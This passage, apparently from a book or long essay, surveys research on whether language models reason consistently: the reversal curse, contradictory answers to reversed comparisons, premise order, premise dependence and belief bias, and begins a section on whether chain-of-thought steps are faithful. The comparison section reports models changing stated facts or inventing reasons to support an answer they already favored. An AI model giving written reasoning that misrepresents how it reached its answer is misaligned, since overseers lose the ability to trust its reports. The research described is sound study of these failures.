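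The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objected that structured symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives his example of a machine that writes sentences from a stock of names and verbs but is programmed to allow "John loves Mary" and forbid "Mary loves John". *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) maintains that symbolic systems predict systematicity "by default", though it finds good reasons to reject Fodor and Pylyshyn's broader conclusions about networks. Aizawa's machine shows that this default depends on the program treating all names alike.

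Current language models write "Mary loves John" as easily as "John loves Mary". This only partly answers Fodor and Pylyshyn, because their claim was about the mind's internal representations, as *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) points out. A more demanding test is whether a model that has learned a fact in one direction can use it in the other.

### The reversal curse

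Berglund, Tong and colleagues ran this test in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), using invented facts that no model could have seen before, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The name always came before the description in one set of 30 facts and after it in another set of 30. Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the order. A third set presented its facts in both orders, to give models a chance to learn that such facts are reversible. Berglund and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on all three sets and then asked new questions about the first two.

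When the question followed the order of the training text, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7 percent of the description-first facts and the right description for 50.0 percent of the name-first facts. When the question reversed the order, its accuracy fell to 0.1 and 0.0 percent, respectively. On reversed questions, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. Larger models and more data did not improve performance on reversed questions.

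Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 correctly named the parents of well-known celebrities 79 percent of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent's name, it named the celebrity in only 33 percent of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. GPT-4 had named the parent in all of these pairs, so the gap is between 100 and 33 percent. GPT-4's training may have led it to avoid discussing private individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

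The training objective explains why learning "A is B" need not make "B is A" more probable. For the sentence about Uriah Hawthorne, pretraining penalizes a low value of

p(*Abyssal Melodies* | "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of").

The reversed question depends on a different quantity,

p(Uriah Hawthorne | "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is"),

and the sentence puts no direct pressure on that. Probability theory doesn't link them either, because a language model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, and these are two different strings. Any improvement in the second would have to come from the way the network happens to store the first.

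Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, describe an earlier proof by Zhu and colleagues that a one-layer transformer, a very simple network, does not learn "B is A" from training on "A is B". The training strengthens the weight leading from A to B but not the one from B to A, so the probability of the forward answer approaches 1 while that of the reverse answer never rises above chance.

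The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues showed GPT-3 three worked examples, then gave it each statement in one order and asked for it in the other. Even the smallest version, with 350 million weights, was right 100 percent of the time for name-first facts and 96.67 percent for description-first facts. A model can find the right words in the prompt and copy them, but when the fact isn't there, it has to retrieve the name from its weights, given a description that training never used as a cue.

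The reversal curse is weak evidence that language models can't understand converse relations. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested this explanation against the order of the training text in a controlled experiment, and attributed the curse to the order. When the text included both orders, forward and reverse accuracy became nearly identical. The curse does show that a model doesn't work out the obvious consequences of a text while training on it.

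People also recall some things better in one direction. Most people can recite the alphabet much faster forward than backward, and Berglund and colleagues cite several studies in which people found lists harder to recall in reverse. They also cite research in which monkeys and apes that had learned something in one order often failed to transfer it to the other. But recalling a list is quite different from recalling a fact about a composer, and Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect as stark as the models' near-zero scores.

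### Remedies and what they change

The simplest remedy is to train on text in both directions, as *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) proposed. The paper also explains that the problem was easy to miss because internet text probably already contains the most common facts in both orders, so a model can learn each direction separately.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, argue against the view, once common among researchers, that models that read from left to right cannot avoid the curse without such text. By changing the training data, they got a model with a billion weights to answer 50 percent of reversed questions, compared with almost none when it trained only on forward facts.

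Another remedy is to change what the model predicts. In masked training, the developer hides tokens at random and trains the model to fill them in from the text on both sides. Masked diffusion models also generate text this way, starting from a row of hidden tokens and filling them in over several steps. The reversal curse is much weaker in these models, and people often attribute this to their use of text on both sides of a gap.

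Jeon and colleagues find this explanation incomplete. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches a model to recover A when B is on its right, but the reversed question puts B on the left. They analyzed a one-layer masked model in which B adds α × *Y* to the score for A. *Y* measures how strongly B supports A, regardless of their positions. α measures how much the hidden position draws on B, which depends on where the two words are. Training in one arrangement raises *Y*, which increases B's contribution in both. For example, if α is 0.6 in the trained arrangement and 0.5 in the reversed one, raising *Y* from 1 to 4 increases B's contribution from 0.6 to 2.4 in the trained arrangement and from 0.5 to 2.0 in the reversed one. The proof relies on idealized assumptions about α, but two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, behaved consistently with it.

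A model may get better at answering reversed questions without having begun to infer one direction from the other. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside models to see what masking changes. Most of their training facts appeared in both directions, but they held back the reverse of the facts they tested. On invented celebrities, models given ordinary next-token training scored close to zero. With masked examples added, Gemma-3 4B, a left-to-right model from 2025, reached 45.0 percent, and BERT-Large, an older masked model, reached 86.4 percent. Accuracy fell to zero when training never masked the name that the reversed question would ask for.

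Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared each model's internal activity for a fact and for its reverse. The two were far apart, whereas they should have been close together if the model stored a single fact that it could read from either end. A simple classifier also failed to detect any distinctive step from a fact to its reverse. In Gemma, that step looked no different from the step to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, although their classifier could not have detected a more complicated link.

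This fits Jeon and colleagues' analysis. Their model has one number for how strongly word B supports word A and a separate number for the reverse. Masking can train both because it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B.

In Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, a mind would hold one structured thought containing both names. But structure alone wouldn't make the thought easy to find from both names. A phone book contains complete entries, yet someone who has only a number must search entry by entry to find the name.

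As of 2026, ordinary next-token training still produces the reversal curse, though several methods reduce it. These experiments used fairly small models, so we can't tell from them how often the largest commercial models fail. Those models can also search the web, which puts the fact into the prompt, and even the smallest GPT-3 model could reverse a fact in its prompt.

### Comparisons asked both ways

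The reversal curse can't easily explain contradictory answers to "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", because both names appear in both questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) put 4,834 such pairs to a range of models in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. For example, they asked whether Lota, Chile, has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. In each pair, the correct answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

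Some contradictions are bound to arise by accident. Suppose a model gets 5 percent of all questions wrong, independently of one another. The possible results for a pair are:

- Both right: 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent
- "Yes" to both: 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75 percent
- "No" to both: 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75 percent
- Both wrong: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent

The model contradicts itself in 9.5 percent of pairs without favoring either answer. A biased model would answer "yes" to both questions in a pair more often than "no" to both, or the reverse. In 4,834 pairs, accidental errors would produce about 230 contradictions of each kind. If there were instead 300 of the "yes" kind and 160 of the "no" kind, the total would be almost the same, but a gap that large would arise by chance far less than once in a million tries. As a share of all pairs, the gap always equals the error rate on questions whose answer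 is "no" minus the error rate on questions whose answer is "yes", even if the errors are not independent.

A model can lean toward "yes" on one topic and "no" on another, and the two would cancel out in a combined count. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore measured the lean separately for each topic and type of comparison. They collected ten answers to every question and flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

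1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Its answers on that topic leaned at least 5 points toward "yes" or "no".
3. The question it did worse on was the one that this lean would lead it to get wrong.

A model that made random errors 5 percent of the time would get five or more of ten answers wrong on only about 6 questions in 100,000, so we would expect random errors alone to flag less than one pair in the whole set. The following rates therefore count stable contradictions, not every "yes, yes" or "no, no".

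| Developer | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini 13.49%, ChatGPT-4o 0.49%, GPT-4o (August 2024) 0.37% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku 7.42%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.84%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 0.45% |
| Anthropic, with reasoning on | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.25% with a long limit on its reasoning, 0.04% with a short one |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro 6.54%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.17%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.14% |
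| Alibaba | Qwen 32B 4.50% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B (pretraining only) 3.25%, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct 2.09% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 1.23%, DeepSeek R1 0.37% |

When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their hemispheres and correctly answered "no" 198 times out of 200. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" 126 times out of 200, often on the grounds that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. It had the facts it needed for both questions but applied a different standard to each. Arcuschin and colleagues present such cases mainly as evidence that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer.

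More often, models changed the facts they stated. A model might give a film different release dates in its two answers. Among the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs, a median of 52 percent of those pairs involved changed facts alone, and a median of 18 percent involved a changed argument with the same facts. The errors regularly supported the answer the model already favored. Rewording a question may cause a model to recall a different date, but that wouldn't explain this pattern.

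The reasoning models did better than comparable models without reasoning, but part of their advantage may come from declining to answer. With the short reasoning limit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to give a clear "yes" or "no" at least once on 27.1 percent of the questions, compared with 6.5 percent with the long limit. With the long limit, it sometimes made up reasons for an answer.

Rates below about 2 percent are hard to interpret. One of the researchers reread a sample of the final questions and judged 2.0 percent of the pairs ambiguous. For instance, sources give very different areas for the Venezuelan city of Mérida, depending on which boundary they use. Ambiguity could therefore explain many of the contradictions in the best models, though not GPT-4o-mini's 13.49 percent. Arcuschin and colleagues also chose obscure places, books and people to make the questions hard, so the rates probably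 overstate how often models contradict themselves in ordinary use. The newest models in the test date from the first half of 2025.

### Inferences turned round

A test of reversed inferences has to distinguish contraposition from conversion. In *Flip It and Reverse It*, an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth, Smith (2026) tested four models on everyday decisions, using two changes that she treats as preserving meaning. One reordered the answer options, and the other, which she calls contrapositive-style, swapped the premise and the conclusion that the model had chosen. The models were fully consistent in 46 to 66 percent of cases, and more often when they rated the connection between premise and conclusion as likely.

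Reordering the options should not change the answer, so failures on that test count against a model. The second change is harder to assess, because a good reasoner may rightly reject the result of swapping premise and conclusion without negating them (conversion). Rain is good evidence that people are carrying umbrellas, but umbrellas may be weaker evidence of rain in a city where people also use them against the sun. The link between plausibility and consistency may therefore exist partly because some connections hold in both directions and others don't.

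*LogiConBench* avoids this problem by using formal logic to decide which combinations of statements can be true together. "If P, then Q" allows three combinations: both true, both false, or P false and Q true. A model that wrongly accepted the converse would reject the third combination. The benchmark builds larger problems by combining such statements using negation, "and" and "or". It also includes transitivity, the rule that if P implies Q and Q implies R, then P implies R.

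In the easiest of the benchmark's three tasks, a model sees up to five statements, each labeled true or false, and has to decide whether the labels contradict one another. Guessing would score 50 percent. With five statements and no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 87.5 percent, Grok 4 Fast 85.9 percent and DeepSeek R1 79.5 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 48.75 percent. It was right about 95.1 percent of the consistent sets but only 2.4 percent of the contradictory ones, so it was answering "consistent" nearly every time, and a test with only consistent sets would have missed this.

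Some low scores may reflect difficulty with the format rather than with logic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on sets of five statements rose from 57.05 to 86.75 percent when the prompt included three worked examples. In a harder task, models must list every combination of labels that avoids contradiction. GPT-5 gave a complete and correct list about 34 percent of the time, and most other models did so less than 1 percent of the time. Five statements have 32 possible combinations of labels, and a single omission counts as failure, so these scores don't measure how close the models came.

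### Premises in a different order

Reordering premises is the simplest of the four reversals because it never changes what follows from them. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) found in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that reordering still changed what models could prove. They wrote logic problems with invented words, such as "If fum, then wozz", and counted an answer as correct only if every step of the proof was valid. Some versions listed the rules in the order the proof uses them, and others mixed or reversed that order.

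GPT-4-turbo proved 96.5 percent of the problems that needed twelve rules when the rules were listed in proof order, and between 76.0 and 84.5 percent when they were listed in other orders. On the same problems, Google's PaLM 2-L fell from 88.0 percent to 57.5 percent when the order was exactly reversed, and GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 30.0 percent to 2.0 percent or less. The models tended to apply the rules in the order listed, and when they couldn't yet use the next rule, they often invented the missing fact.

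Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect in school mathematics. When they rearranged the sentences in 220 problems without changing the answers, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1 to 85.0 percent. That drop is probably larger than a random rearrangement would cause, because they chose the new orders partly with a program that tried one after another until a model failed.

These are failures of transformation invariance, and they are stronger evidence against a model's reasoning than the reversal curse is, because every premise is in the prompt. People also find some orders easier, but Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that order doesn't drastically affect how well people solve simple problems of this kind. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, still list sensitivity to order as a weakness of language models and trace it partly to transformers'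 design, in which each position can draw only on the text before it. However, the four models Chen and colleagues tested all predate reasoning models, which can go back over the premises in a long chain of thought, so the effect may be much smaller now.

### Direct and step-by-step answers

Consistency tests can also compare a model's direct answer to a complex question with the answer it reaches in steps. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, take the name from operads, mathematical structures that describe how operations plug into one another. One of their examples is "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?" The model answers this directly, and separately answers when the war ended, who was president then, and who that president's wife was. The model is operadically consistent on the question if the two final answers agree.

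Bottman and colleagues applied a two-step version of this test to twelve models on four sets of questions. Models whose answers agreed more often were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94. The researchers fitted this relationship to eleven of the models and predicted the accuracy of the twelfth to within 3.0 percentage points on average, without knowing which of its answers were correct. Asking a model the same question repeatedly and measuring how often it agreed with itself worked about as well on two of the sets, but on the other two the correlation was only about 0.45. A different route to the answer can expose a mistake that the model makes every time, which repetition would miss.

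A disagreement doesn't always mean the model reasoned badly, because breaking up a question can lose information. If the model's answer to the first step is just "1945", the next question has two correct answers, since Franklin Roosevelt was president until April of that year and Harry Truman after that. The steps could then lead to Eleanor Roosevelt, while the correct direct answer is Bess Truman.

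### Consistent but wrong

Consistent answers aren't necessarily true either. A system that had learned a map of the world with north and south exchanged would get every question about which of two places is farther north wrong, but would never contradict itself. Similarly, a model that has stored the wrong area for Lota may wrongly say that Lota is larger than Buffalo and that Buffalo is smaller than Lota. Such pairs would pass Arcuschin and colleagues' test because the model is equally inaccurate on both questions.

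Those wrong answers could come from good reasoning, since the conclusion that Buffalo is smaller follows from the mistaken area. But they could also come from two separate memories, like the ones Coda-Forno and colleagues think their models stored. Reversal tests are most informative about reasoning when the premises are in the prompt and are too unfamiliar for the model to have stored the answers. The tests should also include invalid conversions, because otherwise a system could pass by accepting every reversal.

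## Dependence on the premises given

A model doesn't necessarily use the premises in its prompt. It may reach the right conclusion because the conclusion is familiar, or because questions with that wording usually have that answer. A tester can check whether the model uses a premise by changing it and seeing whether the model's conclusion changes accordingly.

### Changing one premise

Suppose a prompt says that every shop on Mill Street closes on Mondays, that the bakery is on Mill Street, and that today is Monday. It then asks whether these statements imply that the bakery is closed today, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.92. The tester changes the second statement to "the bakery is not on Mill Street", holds the rest fixed, and measures again. This is an intervention, and the size of its effect is

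p(conclusion | premise, rest) − p(conclusion | changed premise, rest)

If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.92 to 0.05, the effect is 0.87, so the model's answer depended on where the bakery is. If it falls only to 0.88, the effect is 0.04, and something else produced most of the original probability. The model may output "yes" for nearly every question of this form, or it may associate bakeries with closing on Mondays.

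The tester has to word the question carefully. A bakery on another street may also close on Mondays, so the changed statements don't show whether it is open or closed. A model asked "Is the bakery closed?" could reasonably remain somewhat confident that it is, whereas "Do the statements imply that the bakery is closed?" has a definite answer. The conclusion must also depend on the changed premise. If the prompt added that the baker had locked up and gone on vacation, moving the bakery to another street shouldn't change the answer.

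Premise-dependence also requires that irrelevant changes have no effect. Renaming Mill Street throughout, or adding that the bakery has a blue door, should leave the probability near 0.92. As with transformation invariance, a model that answered "yes" to everything would pass this part of the test, while a model that switched its answer after any edit would pass the part that edits needed premises. Using both kinds of edit can catch both models.

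When a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, researchers can estimate them by running the same prompt many times and counting the answers. If "yes" answers fall from 92 to 88 between two prompts run 100 times each, the difference could easily be chance, whereas a fall to 5 is too large for that. Most published experiments instead compare accuracy on original and changed questions. Accuracy is a coarser measure, because a model can get a changed question wrong either by ignoring the change or by trying to use it and making a mistake.

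### Classifiers that never saw the premise

Researchers were checking for this problem before chatbots became popular. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Poliak and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained classifiers that received only the hypothesis. On six of ten datasets, these classifiers did significantly better than always choosing the most common label.

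Gururangan and colleagues described the same problem that year and traced it to how people had written the examples. Workers asked to write a sentence contradicting a caption often used a word such as "nobody", so such words predicted the label.

The score of a classifier that never receives the premise shows how well a system can do on a dataset without making any inference. A high score doesn't show that other systems ignore the premise when they receive it. Researchers still train these classifiers, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses one in a method meant to make models rely less on clues that are available without the premise.

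Language models can have a similar bias for a different reason. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna et al., 2023) paired each hypothesis with a random premise that did not entail it. The models wrongly claimed entailment more often when they judged the hypothesis to be attested, meaning roughly that they treated it as a known fact.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) explains that this attestation bias makes a model behave much like a classifier that never sees the premise, but that the bias comes from facts absorbed in pretraining rather than quirks in a labeled dataset. Writing the examples more carefully therefore won't remove the bias if they are still about well-known facts.

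### Believable conclusions

People also judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. The argument "All birds hatch from eggs, and all ducks hatch from eggs, so all ducks are birds" contains only true statements, but it isn't valid, since replacing ducks with turtles makes the conclusion false and leaves the premises true. The argument "All mammals can fly, and all whales are mammals, so all whales can fly" is valid, although its conclusion is absurd. Someone with a strong belief bias would accept the argument about ducks and reject the one about whales.

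In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) compared people and models on three tasks. Both answered simple entailment questions fairly reliably, and the content influenced them only modestly. On syllogisms, which are short arguments like the one about ducks, the believability of the conclusion biased both.

The third task was the Wason selection task, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. If the rule is "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other", they need to turn over the vowel and the odd number, and most people miss the odd number. Both people and models did better when the rule described a realistic situation.

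Later studies found the same bias in newer models. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites Bertolazzi and colleagues, who found that models choosing among several conclusions to a syllogism favored plausible ones, whether or not they followed from the premises. It also cites Balappanawar and colleagues, who found similar effects across a range of other logical rules.

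Belief bias is a poor reason to deny that models reason, because people have it too and still reason. But sharing this bias with people doesn't show that models reason as people do. A model might favor believable conclusions because its training text contains many more true statements than absurd ones. Some belief bias is sensible. If a conclusion is false, a premise is false or a step is invalid, so disbelieving the conclusion is a good reason to recheck the argument. But belief bias leads to mistakes when the question is only whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

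### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

Some premises, such as that numbers are in base 10, are so familiar that people rarely state them. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed such premises in eleven tasks and stated the new ones in the prompt. For example, 35 + 26 is 61 in base 10 but 62 in base 9, where a column carries when it reaches nine. A model with a general procedure for addition should be able to apply it in either base.

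Wu and colleagues also asked the models an easier question for each task to check whether they had understood the new rule. For base 9, the question was which number follows a given one. The table shows some of the results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Understood the changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 98.2% in base 10 | 38.6% in base 9 | 90.0% |
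| Working out what a program does | 73.5% when lists count from 0 | 24.8% when lists count from 1 | 90.9% |
| Placing objects on a map | 98.0% with the usual directions | 71.0% with north and south swapped | 100% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | 98.8% with mostly true premises | 82.7% with premises that defy common sense | 97.4% |

GPT-4 usually understood the changed rule but often failed to apply it. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. This suggests that part of its skill came from having seen many similar sums. With sixteen worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4 percent, so it could follow the new rule much better than its first score suggests.

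The logic task had only 81 problems. GPT-4 answered 80 correctly with the original premises and 67 after Wu and colleagues rewrote them. They also asked each model which of the original premises and conclusions were true. All four models they tested were more accurate when the model's answer about whether a conclusion was true matched the correct answer about whether it followed from the premises, which is what belief bias would produce.

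Wu and colleagues conclude that models can both reason and recite, to different degrees on different tasks. They acknowledge that some changed tasks may be harder than the originals, for instance because sums in base 9 tend to have more digits. They hypothesize that people would also do worse at first but could adapt given enough time.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. A rough comparison for 2026 is the sharp drop in models' performance on *EsoLang-Bench* when they had to use unusual programming languages. Those languages differ from Python in almost every way, whereas Wu and colleagues changed only the number at which list indexing starts.

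### Grade-school problems with new numbers

The best-known tests of dependence on the premises use GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 grade-school math problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. The answer should change with the numbers, which are relevant to it, but not with the names.

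Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. The small model Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0 to 82.1 percent, but GPT-4o fell only from 95.0 to 94.9 percent. Scores also varied from one set of 100 versions to another. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally, and that some models' training data may have included the original problems.

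Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that much of this variation should be expected. If a model has a 95 percent chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 2.2. Scores between 91 and 98, roughly the range for GPT-4o, are therefore unsurprising.

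Ivanova and colleagues also pointed out that the new versions may be harder. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues published as an example, the original problem has 62 toys, but the new versions have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 86.6 percent of the time with numbers close to the original and 82.1 percent with the larger ones. That gap of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9, though it comes from a single template.

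Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they have a different view of what reasoning requires. They think a solver should get either every version of a problem right or none, depending on whether it understands the problem, so any variation between versions counts against a model. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. Their reply is most convincing when only the names change, because the arithmetic stays the same. When the numbers change too, a model can set up the problem correctly and still add incorrectly. The standard is strict even for name changes, since people also make slips, though Mirzadeh and colleagues think these are very rare on simple problems.

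In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the original open models, using a statistical method that accounts for the relatedness of versions of the same problem. Only eight models showed a significant change, and the size of the numbers explained about half of those cases. For five of the eight, the effect was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, but these results give little support to the general claim that models fail when the numbers change. Długosz and colleagues didn't examine the irrelevant clauses, which caused much larger drops.

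### Clauses that should not matter

Mirzadeh and colleagues made another set of problems by adding a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

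| Model | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

These drops are far too large for chance or bigger numbers to explain. But the test is fair only if the added clause is irrelevant, and Apple, where most of the team worked, did not release this set of problems. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to recreate it. The experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write a clause for each of 1,000 problems, which gave them 945 usable ones. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses truly irrelevant. In one rejected clause, a review had found that three of a basketball player's baskets were 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers, which could easily change his total.

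On all 945 problems, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped much as it had in the original study. On the 117 approved problems, it fell by at most 2 points, which the experimenters couldn't distinguish from zero. They concluded that the models had reasonably assumed the extra information was there for a purpose, and that the original findings no longer describe the best models.

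The claim about newer models doesn't follow. The post tested a version of GPT-4o from the time of the original study, and that model's drop also disappeared on the approved problems. The choice of clauses therefore explains the result better than progress since 2024 does.

The filter relied on one model's judgment of what other models should disregard, so it may also have kept the clauses that are easiest to ignore. When Claude Opus was the judge, it approved about three times as many clauses, but the drop still disappeared. The sample is also small: a score of 95 percent on 117 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points.

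Some of the original errors are also hard to explain as reasonable readings of the problem. Another published problem is to find how much Liam should pay now for school supplies, given their current prices and the fact that prices were 10 percent lower last year. o1-preview calculated the total using last year's prices. The original drops in accuracy probably came from both real mistakes and reasonable readings of unclear problems, but nobody can tell the proportion without the original data.

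*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates some of these effects by comparing irrelevant clauses with filler clauses that contain the same number in a purely descriptive context. This filler lowered accuracy by 6.7 points when models answered directly and by 5.2 points when they wrote a chain of thought. The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy about one and a half times as much as the filler in direct answers and about twice as much with a chain of thought. Filler without digits had no detectable effect.

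An extra number therefore caused some errors even when it had no apparent bearing on the calculation. Ambiguity doesn't explain those errors well, but it might explain some of the additional errors caused by the irrelevant clauses.

### Repeated premises

Repeating a premise avoids any dispute about relevance, because a second copy can't change what follows. Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues, in *There’s No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, tested this at Cardiff University with very simple logic problems. One of their examples has three premises:

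- Alice is not judgmental or Alice is sincere.
- Alice is judgmental or Alice is timid.
- Alice is not timid.

Since Alice isn't timid, she must be judgmental, and since she is judgmental, she must be sincere. No problem needed more than three steps of this kind.

Ariyani and colleagues trained several small models on 100,000 such problems. On new problems generated in the same way, Llama-3.1-8B got at least 97.6 percent right at every level of difficulty. In two other sets of problems, its accuracy fell when they copied up to ten premises to the end of the list. It also fell, by up to 14 percent, when they moved the simplest premises, such as "Alice is not timid", to the start.

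Training on problems with repeated premises reduced the first effect but didn't remove it. Training with the simple premises in different positions narrowed those gaps, but accuracy on the hardest problems in one set fell. Ariyani and colleagues conclude that the models had learned shortcuts that worked on the training problems.

This is good evidence about small models that answer immediately, as Ariyani and colleagues trained theirs to do, but much weaker evidence about reasoning models. Without any special training, OpenAI's o3-mini scored between 98.0 and 100 percent on every set, including one in which some premises were already repeated. On the hardest problems in that set, GPT-4o scored 51.2 percent, about chance, and 65.6 percent when the prompt asked for a chain of thought. The reasoning models of 2026 are much stronger than o3-mini, so simple repetition probably affects them little,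 but good scores on these sets wouldn't show how they handle longer problems.

### Altered riddles and missing premises

An altered riddle changes a premise that the familiar answer needs. In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car accident and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. If the riddle instead states that the surgeon is the boy's father, the question contains the answer, but users have often shown chatbots replying that the surgeon is the mother.

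Such examples spread because they are funny, so they don't show how often models fail. A model may also treat the altered wording as a misquotation, but it should then mention the discrepancy instead of silently answering the original riddle. A better test compares many pairs of questions and also tests people, as Li and colleagues did with their car wash pairs.

A tester can also delete a premise. If a problem says that a farmer sells eggs for $3 a dozen and asks how much she earned today, the right response is that it depends on how many she sold. In 2025, Fan and colleagues reported that reasoning models often responded to such questions with very long chains of thought, while models not trained to reason identified the missing premise sooner and gave shorter answers. This may be because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a model for always producing an answer.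 In 2026, Wu, Xue and colleagues found that models still often accepted the impossible premises they were given.

In *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, Larson makes the opposite complaint, that models keep questioning premises the user has already settled. He distinguishes asking whether to accept a claim from asking what follows if it is true. If a doctor says a biopsy has confirmed skin cancer, the conversation normally moves on to treatment, but Larson says models often return to whether the diagnosis is certain. He attributes this to training that rewards caution. He presents no data, so his essay doesn't show how common the problem is. Addressing the first complaint by training models to challenge doubtful premises could make them worse at accepting premises for the sake of argument.

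### Who has to supply the premises

zalgotext complained that the model had needed to be given the rules. That complaint has no force when nobody could know the rules in advance, since a person who has never heard the rules of a card game can't work out who won either. The relevant test is whether the model's conclusions change when the rules change.

Failing to supply obvious background knowledge is a different fault from reasoning incorrectly. An adult should know without being told that a car must be at the car wash to be washed there. A model that overlooks this may still draw correct conclusions from the premises it does consider, as a theorem prover does when its user leaves one out.

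A tester can distinguish the two abilities by adding the missing premise to the prompt. If the model then switches from "walk" to "drive", it could use the premise but had not applied it on its own. If it still answers "walk", its conclusion doesn't depend on the premise even when the prompt states it. The models that answered 185 to the kiwi problem made the reverse mistake, acting on a premise the problem didn't state, that small kiwis don't count.

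## Dependence on the model's own written steps

A chain of thought looks like an argument whose steps lead to a conclusion. The model may use these steps as premises, or it may reach its answer in some other way, in which case the steps make no difference to it. A tester can check whether the answer depends on the steps.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A chain can be faithful without affecting the answer, as when someone multiplies 17 by 24 mentally and then writes down the working accurately. A chain that does affect the answer can still be unfaithful if it leaves out something else that influenced the model.

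### How to test whether the steps matter

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a question about an invented people, the Huhulians. Thirty percent of them own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. Asked what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four, the model multiplies 0.3 by 0.24 in its chain of thought and answers 7.2 percent. A tester can intervene in five ways:

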